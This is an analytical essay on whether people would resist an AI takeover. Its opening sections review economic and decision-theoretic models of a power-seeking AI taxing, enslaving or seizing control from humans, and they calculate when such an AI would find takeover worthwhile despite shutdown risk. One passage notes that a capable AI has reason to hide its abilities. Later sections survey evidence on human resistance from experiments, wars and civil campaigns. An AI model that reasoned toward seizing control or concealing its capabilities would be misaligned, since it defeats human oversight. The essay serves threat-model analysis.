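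An AI this strong might still want what people produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines one that cares nothing for human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own. While governments can still punish theft, the AI may prefer to buy the zinc. Once it is too strong to punish, Thompson assumes that people never try to punish it, because trying would only add to their losses. The AI's interest in their future output then protects them.

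If people can move to the territory of a rival AI, the AI ruling them has a reason to take less. Even if they are trapped, a patient AI will tax them rather than take everything. Suppose taking everything would bring it 10 this year and 2 in each later year, because people would have little reason to go on producing, while a tax would bring in 6 every year, starting this year. The AI prefers the tax if it values income next year more than half as much as the same income this year, and so on for each later year.

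Thompson's bleakest case is an AI with only one chance to take from people and no stake in their future. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. This resistance needs neither bravery nor much organisation, because few people will work hard for goods that a thief is sure to take.

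But the AI in this case can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. It cannot threaten to punish them for working too little, as slaveholders did. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient AI would feed, educate and care for its slaves if doing so raised their output. He counts that as better than catastrophe. His argument is more reassuring about human survival than about human control, because people who live as taxpayers or slaves of an AI they can never remove have still suffered an AI takeover.

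Mohseni (2026) is less hopeful in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, which examines whether AI that doesn't care about people would leave them at least as well off as they were before it existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and people might then get less than they had before if the AI could fight them or outbid them for land and energy. In Mohseni's model, people's leverage comes from the value of their cooperation to the AI and the costs they could impose on it. Together, these must exceed the share of resources people need to be as well off as before.

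Suppose AI makes resources so productive that people need only 20% of them to match their old standard of living. If the AI could do 90% as well without people, their cooperation gives them leverage equal to 10% of what it could produce. To secure the 20% they need, they must also be able to destroy more than another 10%. If the AI's potential output then grew tenfold while the damage people could do stayed the same, damage equal to 10% of the old output would be only 1% of the new.

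Thompson expects people to remain useful even to an AI that is better than them at everything, because its time would be better spent on harder work. Mohseni replies that people's contribution must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they need, and that this contribution falls to nothing once the AI can do without them. They disagree more about how long an AI would need people than about its incentives. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't show, that the AI's independence will grow and that the relative cost of fighting people will fall.

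Once the AI no longer needs people, strikes stop working, and only resistance that damages the AI is still effective. Mohseni recommends that people preserve their ability to do such damage. They may also need to act before the AI becomes independent of them. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the AI's progress, and will if they expect to be worse off later, but a capable AI has reason to hide its abilities so that they don't know when to stop it.

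### A takeover that cannot fail

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that faces even less risk in trying to seize control, because the attempt always succeeds. Until the AI tries, there is a fixed chance in each time step that humans will shut it down permanently. Taking over removes that risk but carries a one-time penalty.

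An AI might value each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's and face a 1% risk of shutdown per step. If it never takes over, it can expect about 50 steps' worth of reward, after discounting. If it takes over at once, it can expect 99, minus the cost of the takeover. It will take over if that cost is below 48.75 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI, which values each step at 90% of the one before and faces a 10% risk of shutdown, would take over only if the cost were below about 3.74.

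Human resistance affects this decision only by increasing the reward the AI must give up to take over. Greater readiness to shut the AI down can even make takeover more attractive. If the risk of shutdown rose from 1% to 10% per step, Saklakov's formula implies that the more patient AI would give up as much as about 90 steps' worth of reward to take over, almost twice as much as before. A real population that watched its AIs more closely might also be harder to overpower, but the model leaves this out because it assumes that takeover succeeds. This omission matters a great deal because, if failure were possible and meant permanent shutdown, the patient AI facing a 1% risk would need about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if the attempt itself didn't require giving up any reward.

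Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, they shut it down, so no stable peace is possible. Peace requires the AI to expect that fighting would leave it worse off, either because it cares about people or because a takeover would lose it too much or be too likely to fail. The humans in this model act decisively before a takeover but can do nothing after one. Most people in takeover scenarios hesitate beforehand, partly because they don't know what the AI wants, whereas Saklakov assumes that both sides know each other's incentives.

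### When people are less calculating, or less united

Thompson's case of an AI that governments can still punish shows how people might gain from being less calculating. Suppose the AI wants zinc, and people would lose 5 if it stole the zinc and 8 if they punished the theft. People who weigh these losses will let the theft go, so the AI steals. Thompson assumes that the AI prefers trading to being punished, so it would buy the zinc if people were known to punish theft regardless of their losses. They would lose nothing by being stubborn as long as the AI believed they would punish it. If the AI were too strong to punish, stubbornness would only add to their losses.

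People may get less than any of these calculations suggest if they are divided. Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker, and Mohseni treats humanity the same way in most results. But Mohseni also considers an AI that can buy what it needs from several identical groups. The groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they sell. So if a few suppliers are willing to sell, most of humanity may gain nothing by refusing.

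## Why do people fight when they expect to lose?

In the bargaining model, people turn down the best deal on offer only if they misjudge the odds or value fighting itself. Economists have observed people giving up small sums of money just to refuse for four decades, and psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have studied refusals that could get people killed.

### Turning down money

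In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything, so a responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, but most people refuse it. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers usually offer 40–50% of the money and that few responders accept much less than 20%. *Ultimatum game*, a reference page on decision theory, quotes results in which 92% of responders accepted $4 out of $10, 51% accepted $3, 33% accepted $2 and 26% accepted $1.

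Each refusal costs the responder money, but a proposer who expects refusals has good reason to offer more. At those acceptance rates, the proposer would earn an average of 0.26 × $9 = $2.34 by offering $1 and 0.92 × $6 = $5.52 by offering $4, while offering half could earn at most $5.

Refusing a dollar is a cheap way to punish someone for being greedy. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested whether people would still refuse unfair offers when doing so cost them much more. They ran the game in Indian villages, varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000, and nudged proposers towards unfair offers to get enough of them to study. When the sum to be split was about a month's income, responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers. When it was about a year's income, they refused one out of 24. With so few offers, the true rate could be as high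 as a fifth. Still, it makes sense that refusals would become rarer, since even 20% of a year's income is more than two months' pay. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, also found that people accepted smaller shares as the stakes rose, but doubted that any sum would make people stop caring about fairness.

Willingness to refuse also varies between societies. Henrich (2000) found that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon accepted almost any offer, and questioned whether people everywhere make economic decisions in the same way. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) compared 15 societies, from American undergraduates to hunter-gatherers, and found marked differences in how they played.

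People also settle for less when the proposer seems to have earned the stronger position. In experiments that Güth and Kocher describe, players bid for the two roles, and the proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's. Offers then ended up near a third of the money instead of half. People might similarly feel that an AI that had cured diseases and made them richer deserved a larger share.

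People may also find a bad offer less insulting when it comes from a machine. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003) found that people refused low offers from a computer less often than low offers from a person. But that computer had no goals and gained nothing from the split, so it is a poor stand-in for a power-seeking AI.

### What people will not sell

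A takeover would deprive people of things that many of them would never consider selling. Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied such values among 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, said that no benefit to their people could justify such a compromise. This was the view of 46% of the settlers on giving up land, and of more than 80% of the refugees on giving up their right to return to their former homes in what is now Israel.

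Each participant read one of three randomly chosen versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the painful compromise, such as Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added a material benefit, such as $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred. For example, Israel would formally renounce what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

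The material benefit softened opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as a cost-benefit account predicts, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The symbolic concession made absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence, and among absolutist settlers it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters. It didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater trust in the other side's promises doesn't seem to explain the change.

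In two of the six experiments, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity. An AI that offered people comfort in return for control would be proposing a similar trade, and some people might hate the offer more as it became more generous. It is unclear how many would, since the participants had lived through decades of conflict over these particular issues, and the experiments don't show how many people regard human self-government as sacred. The researchers measured anger and support for violence, but few angry people take up arms. In a later article on political violence, Ginges and Atran note that a sacred cause usually moves only a small part of a population to violence.

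### Conviction and firepower

*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports interviews in northern Iraq with 56 fighters who had fought Islamic State at the village of Kudilah, where about 90 of the group's men faced several hundred opponents and more than half of the 90 died. The fighters said which of five things they would do for the values they held sacred. The list included dying, carrying out a suicide attack and letting their families suffer. When they had to choose between a sacred value and a group they belonged to, 59% put at least one value ahead of their family. In an online study in Spain, more than 77% of participants who faced a similar choice put the group first, and for most of them that group was their family.

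The fighters also rated their own side and Islamic State on physical strength (men and weapons) and spiritual strength (conviction and courage). Those who thought their side had more conviction than the enemy were willing to sacrifice more, while their view of the physical balance made no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared among 311 people in Spain, but there the two ratings together explained only 4% of the variation in willingness to sacrifice, compared with 19% among the fighters. *Spiritual over physical formidability* (Tossell, 2022) reports a similar link between personal conviction and the will to fight, from 11 studies of 3,285 people in six countries.

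Gómez and Atran call someone a "devoted actor" if they hold a value sacred and feel inseparable from a group that shares it. *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* (Sheikh, Gómez and Atran, 2016) reports support for the idea among 260 Moroccans from areas associated with militants. But people who are already prepared to die may rate their side's conviction highly for that reason, so the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. The interviews in Iraq also left out deserters and people who never joined, the people most worth asking about giving in.

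An enemy's conviction can also discourage people. In the Spanish studies, participants who thought Islamic State had great spiritual strength were the least willing to make sacrifices for democracy. An AI that never tired or lost heart might have the same effect, though people might equally see no courage in a machine's persistence and so not be discouraged by it.

### Threats that harden their targets

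Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether a threat can make people more willing to resist, even though it gives them more to lose by resisting. They asked 1,761 Americans to read about a dispute with China over US military flights in the East China Sea. Support for using force to defend the American position was 40% when the story mentioned no incident and 64% when it said China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot.

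People may also learn from an attack that the attacker is more hostile than they thought. To separate this from anger, the researchers wrote two more versions in which a Chinese pilot flew dangerously close to an American plane. The planes narrowly missed each other in one version and collided in the other, killing the American pilot. The difference was luck, so readers should have learned the same thing about China from both. Support for force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision. In a final version, the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol, and people were no more willing to fight than when nothing had happened.

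Dafoe and colleagues argue that coercion gives its targets more to lose by backing down, as well as by fighting, because it puts their honour and reputation for standing firm at stake. Participants who read about a Chinese attack that killed a pilot gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot. Reading about the attack changed participants' answers six to ten times as much as reading that the United States had a military advantage in the region rather than a disadvantage.

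However, the attack raised the share of participants who would stand firm whatever the risk of war only from 3% to 6%. They were also answering a survey at home, about a story in which one pilot died rather than a fifth of the world's population. The researchers say it is still unclear when harm makes people more determined and when it makes them give in. Leaders can also hold back, as President Kennedy did when Soviet forces shot down an American plane during the Cuban Missile Crisis, although they may lose support for doing so. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that Chinese leaders who complain of a foreign provocation face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough.

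Judging by the storm, deaths seem to provoke people when they can blame someone. If an AI started a pandemic and nobody traced it to the AI, people might respond as they would to a natural disaster. They would be more likely to want revenge if the AI threatened them openly.

### Fighting in the face of death

Most people in the Warsaw Ghetto didn't know at first that they faced almost certain death. Between July and September 1942, the Germans deported about 265,000 Jews to Treblinka and murdered nearly all of them. They called the deportations resettlement and offered bread and jam to starving people who volunteered. Significant armed resistance began in January 1943, after those who remained had learned what happened at Treblinka. In April, about 750 poorly armed fighters began an uprising that lasted almost a month.

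*Opportunity, Honor, and Action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943* (Einwohner, 2003) uses first-person accounts to argue that the ghetto's fighters acted because they saw no opportunity, whereas many theories of protest hold that people act when they see one. Once the fighters were convinced that they would die whatever they did, they came to see fighting as the honourable way to die and as a defence of the dignity of the Jewish people. Before then, resisting had seemed to endanger people who might otherwise live, since the Germans punished whole communities for the acts of a few.

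*Threat, Resistance, and Collective Action* (Maher 2010) compares revolts at three Nazi camps. At Treblinka in August 1943 and Sobibór that October, prisoners whom the SS had kept alive as workers planned revolts by the whole camp. They had good reason to think the SS would kill them when the work ran out. At Auschwitz in October 1944, the Sonderkommando revolted. They were prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria and periodically killed. The camp's wider underground, whose members could hope to live until the Soviet army arrived, didn't join. Prisoners in the same camp made different choices depending on whether they thought waiting might save them.

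These revolts offered a chance of survival as well as honour. About 300 prisoners escaped from Sobibór, and around 50 of them survived the war. If they had stayed, almost all would have died, so even someone who cared only about surviving had reason to take part.

These accounts come mostly from survivors, who knew how events had ended and wanted to honour the dead. Plots that failed before they began may have left no record. Three camps that had revolts also can't show how often people facing certain death will revolt. At Bełżec, where the Germans murdered more than 400,000 Jews, prisoners never mounted a comparable revolt. The Germans misled the camp's last workers about where they were going, then shot them at Sobibór. According to survivors, prisoners there found notes in the dead workers' clothes warning them that they would be next. The history supports the fairly modest claim that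 hopelessness can remove a reason for waiting, but that people still need to know what awaits them and be able to organise.

In *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood (2003) studied people who had a better chance of staying out of the fighting. The war lasted from 1980 to 1992 and killed about 75,000 people. Wood interviewed about 200 peasants, some of whom had given the guerrillas far more help than the food and water that armed men could demand from anyone. Material gain doesn't explain this support well, because neighbours who gave no such help could also farm land that the landlords had abandoned. Supporters spoke of moral duty and of defying a government that had murdered their relatives and neighbours. They also took pride in changing their own history, which Wood calls "pleasure in agency".

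That pride depends partly on some prospect of success, so it may fade when defeat looks certain. Some of the interviews took place after the war, when peasants had won land and it was easier to be proud of the struggle. Even government killing on this scale did not turn most people in the areas Wood studied into active insurgents.

### Putting honour into the calculation

None of this conduct has to be irrational. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, recommends choosing the act with the best effects. *Ultimatum game* concludes that a rational responder, by that standard, takes the dollar, but this counts only the money and leaves out the satisfaction of refusing. Güth and Kocher conclude from the refusals only that people don't simply maximise their own money, which leaves open that they are rational in a broader sense.

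Suppose people have a probability p of winning. Victory is worth W to them, defeat D and submission S, and fighting itself is worth H, which covers honour, revenge and loyalty. They resist if

pW + (1 − p)D + H > S.

The town in the earlier example had a 20% chance of keeping freedom worth 100 and would have had 10 left after a defeat. The table shows how large H would have to be under three threats or offers.

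| What people expect if they submit | Value of submitting | Value of resisting, without H | What H must be for them to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, as after a defeat | 0 | 20 | Above −20, so they fight even if they dislike fighting |
| A harsh occupation | 30 | 28 | Above 2 |
| A comfortable life without power | 70 | 28 | Above 42 |

If the chance of winning fell to 1%, people facing death would still gain slightly by fighting. People offered a harsh occupation would fight only if they valued fighting at more than 19, and people offered comfort would fight only if they valued fighting at more than 59. Long odds therefore discourage people much more when they have something to gain by submitting.

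This reasoning can become circular, because anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by claiming that H was large. The idea is useful only if there is separate evidence about H. Ginges and colleagues had such evidence because they asked people whether any benefit could justify a compromise, rather than just inferring it from their anger. Their results also show that H can change with the offer. A more generous deal raises S for everyone, but for absolutists it seems to raise H even more.

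Schelling's conditions for coercion imply that people have no reason to obey if they expect to die whether or not they do, and an open threat to exterminate them may also make them want revenge. But an attacker can keep people from expecting death by hiding its intentions, as the Germans did in Warsaw, or by sparing some people long enough that each hopes to survive. Shulman's imagined AI gives the remedy for its disease only to those who surrender. This gives people a reason to obey, so in this respect it is more dangerous than an AI that announces it will kill everybody.

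A credible promise of comfort is harder to refuse because it gives people much more to lose by fighting. If the AI has harmed nobody, they also have less to avenge. The settlement in Veld's scenario, which leaves people the Earth, is an offer of this kind. Some people would reject it on principle, and a more generous version might only make them angrier. The experiments suggest that many others would become more willing to accept as the terms improved.

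## How often has resistance against the odds succeeded?

Since 1800, much weaker sides have won, or at least avoided losing, a little under 30% of their wars. Since 1900, about half of recorded nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers have achieved their aims, compared with about a quarter of violent ones. These rates have changed a lot over time, and they exclude most of the people who gave in without resisting.

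### Wars between unequal sides

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger. The weaker side won 28.5% of them, winning more often in each successive half-century. He estimated each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He included only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

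| Period | Wars the weaker side won | Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The last column comes from an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), which covers slightly fewer wars and ends in 1998. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. This favors the weak as a measure of victory, but it is reasonable for judging takeovers, because an attacker stuck in a stalemate hasn't gained lasting control.

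The article explains the results by strategy. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one aims to break its will to fight. The indirect approach means guerrilla warfare for a weak side and, for a strong side, what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, which includes murdering civilians, holding them in concentration camps and bombing targets of no military value. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted an average of 4.9 years instead of 2.7. Delay hurts strong attackers most, because their leaders have usually promised a quick victory.

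An older theory, by the political scientist Andrew Mack, explains weak sides' victories mainly by their greater resolve. Only the weak side is fighting for survival, so the public or rival elites in the stronger country eventually tire of the war and force its leaders to stop. Arreguín-Toft objects that this can't explain the trend. If a given gap in power always produced the same gap in resolve, weak sides should have done about as well in 1820 as in 1970.

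His own theory has a similar difficulty. If weaker sides had always won 24% of wars in which the approaches matched and 63% of those in which they differed, the changing mix of strategies would have raised their success rate from about 26% in the first period to about 33% in the last. The actual rate rose from 12% to 51%, so strategy probably explains only a small part of the change. Other possible causes include the spread of modern small arms, the rise of nationalism, and Soviet and American support for each other's enemies. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) challenges the view that governments have become less successful against insurgents because of their armies' doctrine or the rebels' weapons and motivation. Unless we know what caused the trend, it is hard to say whether the rate from 1820, the rate from 1970 or neither would apply to a new kind of attacker.

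Attackers have also become less successful in the wars they start. Lindley and Schildkraut's database, "Is War Rational?", shows that states that started wars won more than 70% of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. Many of those attackers must have thought their odds were good.

### Campaigns against governments

A person who seizes power at home faces strikers, protesters and rebels rather than a foreign army. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as a success if it had a discernible effect and achieved its stated aim within two years of ending. By that standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They argue that peaceful campaigns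 attract more people and that a government loses more by attacking them, including some of its own supporters. Among campaigns that governments tried to crush, large-scale defections by soldiers or police more than quadrupled the chance of success. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, nonviolent methods didn't make such defections significantly more likely.

Success has since become rarer. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found similar long-run success rates, 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. From 2010 to 2019, however, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones succeeded. Governments may have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. The average campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at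 its peak, and the average since 2010 only 1.3%. Recent campaigns have also relied heavily on demonstrations and neglected general strikes, which disrupt a government more. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab looks at a narrower group, mass movements that demand democracy, and reports that about 90% of them have been defeated since 2010. But Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, points out that youth-led protests recently toppled governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar, even though governments have more power to watch and repress people than at almost any time in history.

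Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. People may choose peaceful methods when their opponent is already weak, in which case the gap between 53% and 26% would exaggerate their effect. Chenoweth and Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) therefore used statistical models that adjust for other differences, such as how democratic the government was. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran eight of these models. For three of them, the book reports the effect of nonviolence as highly significant, but that significance level comes from a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants. Nonviolence had no significant effect by itself. Dworschak also found that adding just one failed nonviolent campaign to the data would, on average, overturn the main finding. The models with the most complete set of controls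 used only 134 campaigns.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluding that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that the available data provide no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns are much more effective. They add that their findings are not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

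The overall success rate has held up better than the comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin, 2020) added campaigns that earlier researchers had omitted, including some from the nineteenth century, and still found that 48% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. A reply, *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, accepts that several of Anisin's points are valuable and disputes others.

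Activists often cite the "3.5% rule", which holds that no government has withstood a challenge from 3.5% of its population at a peak event. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes it as a tendency rather than a law. The uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 drew more than 6% of the population and still failed, while most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. Organisation and momentum often come before large crowds, so a movement that drew the same numbers without them shouldn't expect the same result.

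Courts, legislatures and elections have a poor record of stopping leaders who dismantle democracy from within. In a study of 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019 by Sweden's V-Dem Institute, nearly 70% of the countries fell into full authoritarian rule, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). But most countries that broke down in this way later moved back toward democracy, especially in the last thirty years.

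### Britain, Finland and Ukraine

In late May 1940, the German army was defeating France and had trapped the British army around Dunkirk. Planners hoped to bring home about 45,000 men. French generals expected Britain to fall within weeks, and the American ambassador in London, Joseph Kennedy, doubted it could hold out. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to find out through Italy what terms Hitler might offer. The War Cabinet argued for three days and decided against it. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, told his colleagues that nations which went down fighting rose again, while those which surrendered tamely were finished.

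The refusal was less reckless than it looks. Britain's chiefs of staff had advised that Germany had most of the advantages, but that Britain could prevent an invasion for as long as its air force survived. Britain had the Channel, a much stronger navy than Germany's and a fighter defence guided by radar. Even without counting the empire, Germany was nowhere near five times stronger on Arreguín-Toft's measure of population and armed forces. But British planners greatly overestimated how vulnerable the German economy was to blockade and bombing. They also assumed full economic support from the United States, which had not promised it, and saw little chance of success without it.

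Ships brought about 338,000 British and Allied soldiers back from Dunkirk, without most of their heavy equipment. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians over the next year, and Arreguín-Toft judges that it stiffened British resolve. Britain and its empire survived 1940 without a major ally, but they could hardly have defeated Germany without the Soviet Union and the United States. By 1945, about 450,000 Britons had died and the country was deep in debt.

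Finland went to war in 1939 partly by mistake. Its foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, thought the Soviet Union was bluffing when it demanded territory. Marshal Mannerheim, who was about to command the army, knew how little artillery and ammunition it had, and urged concessions. When Soviet troops invaded on 30 November, most foreign observers expected Finland to lose quickly, since it had about 3.7 million people and the Soviet Union had some 170 million. Moscow set up a puppet government for Finland, which suggests Stalin hoped to control the whole country.

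Geography helped the Finns hold out for three and a half months. Soviet columns had to keep to a few roads through snow and forest, where Finnish troops on skis split them into smaller groups. On the Karelian Isthmus, the direct route to Finland's main cities, a fortified line held until February. The Finns got less outside help than they had hoped. Sweden sent weapons and volunteers but not its army, and both Sweden and Norway refused passage to a British and French expedition. The prospect of that expedition may still have made Stalin more willing to settle.

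In March 1940, with its army nearly exhausted, Finland accepted harsher terms than those it had rejected in the autumn. It gave up about a tenth of its territory, and more than 400,000 people left their homes there. About 26,000 Finns had died. In return, the Soviet Union dropped its puppet government for Finland. Finland fought the Soviet Union again from 1941, this time alongside Germany, and lost again in 1944, but it kept its own government throughout. A list of wars could fairly count both as Soviet victories, even though the Soviet Union never took over the country. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had let in Soviet troops in 1939 without a fight, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following year. They were also harder to defend than Finland, so the contrast doesn't prove that fighting saved Finland.

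Before Russia invaded in February 2022, American officials gave Ukraine's leaders detailed warnings, including of a Russian plan to land troops at an airport just outside Kyiv. The officials expected the capital to fall quickly, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that it might take only 72 hours. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency later told senators he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight. President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the danger in public, perhaps to avoid panic, and then turned down an American offer to evacuate him.

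Russia made a similar mistake about Ukrainian resolve, and it sent too few troops along too many routes for a serious fight. Ukraine's capacity mattered as well. Ukraine had been fighting Russia and Russian-backed forces since 2014, already had Western anti-tank weapons, and moved many of its aircraft and air defences before the first missiles hit. Intelligence and more weapons arrived through neighbouring NATO countries, which Russia was unwilling to attack. Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv after just over a month.

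Russia failed to seize Kyiv, but the war went on, and at the end of 2022 Russia still held nearly a fifth of Ukraine. By February 2025, Zelensky put the number of Ukrainian soldiers killed at more than 46,000, the United Nations had confirmed more than 12,000 civilian deaths, and nearly seven million refugees were living abroad.

### Melos, Paraguay and Warsaw

In 416 BC, Athens sent more than 3,000 soldiers to the small island of Melos and told its people they could keep their land if they paid tribute, but would be destroyed if they refused. In the account of the Athenian historian Thucydides, who composed much of the dialogue himself, the Melians answered that only fighting left them any hope. They counted on the gods and on Sparta, with which they shared ancestry. The Athenians replied that hope was a dangerous comfort for people with nothing else to rely on. Sparta sent no help. When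 Melos surrendered after a siege, the Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and settled 500 colonists on the island. About eleven years later, after destroying Athens's fleet, the Spartan commander Lysander brought the surviving Melians home.

Paraguay wasn't obviously the weaker side when its ruler, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil in 1864 and Argentina a few months later. It had a large army ready to fight, and he hoped that discontented Argentine provinces would join him. They didn't, and Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay formed an alliance against him. By 1866 the allies had destroyed much of his fleet and invaded Paraguay, and the odds were plainly against him. López met the Argentine president that September to discuss peace, but the allies insisted that López be removed from power, and he fought on. He had hundreds of suspected plotters executed, and by 1869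 he was sending boys into battle. Brazilian soldiers killed him in March 1870. Historians' estimates of the dead range from under a fifth of the population to more than half. Paraguay lost large territories but survived as a state, partly because Brazil and Argentina each wanted to keep the other from taking it. Because López killed his critics, it is impossible to tell how willingly Paraguayans kept fighting.

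The Polish Home Army, the main resistance force in occupied Poland, rose against the Germans in Warsaw on 1 August 1944, the year after the separate revolt in the Jewish ghetto. Soviet troops were approaching the city, and the Home Army's commanders wanted to liberate it first, so that Stalin would have to deal with a Polish authority already in place. They expected to fight for several days and had weapons for only a fraction of their tens of thousands of fighters. Their commander-in-chief, in London, had opposed a rising under these conditions. The Soviet advance stopped across the river. Stalin gave little help, and until September he refused to let Western aircraft use Soviet airfields to supply the city. The fighting lasted 63 days. Between 150,000 and 200,000 civilians died, many of them in massacres in the first week, and the Germans then expelled the survivors and demolished most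 of what was left of the city.

Before the results were known, some of these decisions looked a lot like the successful ones. Churchill was counting on the United States much as the Melians were counting on Sparta. He had better grounds, and a sea his enemy couldn't easily cross, but neither he nor the Melians had a firm commitment of help. Both the successful and the failed cases involved courage and wishful thinking.

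### The cases that go missing

These six cases are famous because of how they ended, so we can't use the three successes among them to estimate how often resistance succeeds. People remember Milley's forecast because it was wrong, and have less reason to remember an accurate forecast that a weak state would fall in a week. A defiant speech also seems more impressive when the speaker goes on to win. If Germany had successfully invaded Britain in 1940, historians might now treat Halifax as the realist whom nobody listened to.

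Datasets have a more systematic version of this problem, called selection bias, when a case's chance of being included is related to the result being studied. Arreguín-Toft's data include only wars that caused about 1,000 battle deaths a year, so they leave out governments that looked at their odds and submitted without a fight. Suppose attackers threaten 100 weak states. Sixty have a 5% chance of winning and give in, while forty have a 30% chance and fight. The weak will win 30% of the recorded wars, although the average chance across all 100 states was only 15%. A state that decides to fight based on that record could be making a serious mistake if it resembles the sixty that gave in.

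Selection can also hide successes. An attacker who expects fierce resistance may never attack, and the data include only wars that took place. Arreguín-Toft also excludes the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality, and powerful allies may have rescued the weaker side in some of these. Nobody knows how far these omissions offset the first kind, so 28.5% could be too high or too low for a weak side that is still deciding what to do.

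The likely bias is clearer for campaigns against governments, where the data probably omit more nonviolent failures than violent ones. Police can break up a peaceful movement in its first week without foreign newspapers noticing, whereas a failed armed revolt usually leaves bodies and reports. Stephan and Chenoweth call the absence of campaigns crushed in their infancy the major limitation of their study. They asked experts to look for omitted failures, and in their later book they tested an extreme case by adding many more nonviolent failures. Even then, violence didn't look more effective in a simple comparison. Still, Dworschak reports that the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 missing campaigns in South America alone. Eleven of them were nonviolent, and only three of those eleven (27%) succeeded, compared with 53% in the original data. An attacker who could detect organisers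 early would stop more campaigns before they were recorded.

### What success required

Guerrillas need somewhere the attacker can't easily reach, such as mountains, forest or a friendly country across the border, and a population willing to feed and inform them. Attackers have won by depriving them of these. Between 1830 and 1859, the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus used forests and mountain forts to hold off the Russian empire. Russian soldiers eventually felled so much of Chechnya's forest that they could bring up heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed. When the British captured the first Boer capital in South Africa in 1900, the Boer commanders were almost evenly split on whether to surrender. Arreguín-Toft writes that faith in British civility led them to choose guerrilla war, which left their farms and families in enemy hands. The British put the families in camps, where as many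 as 28,000 women and children died.

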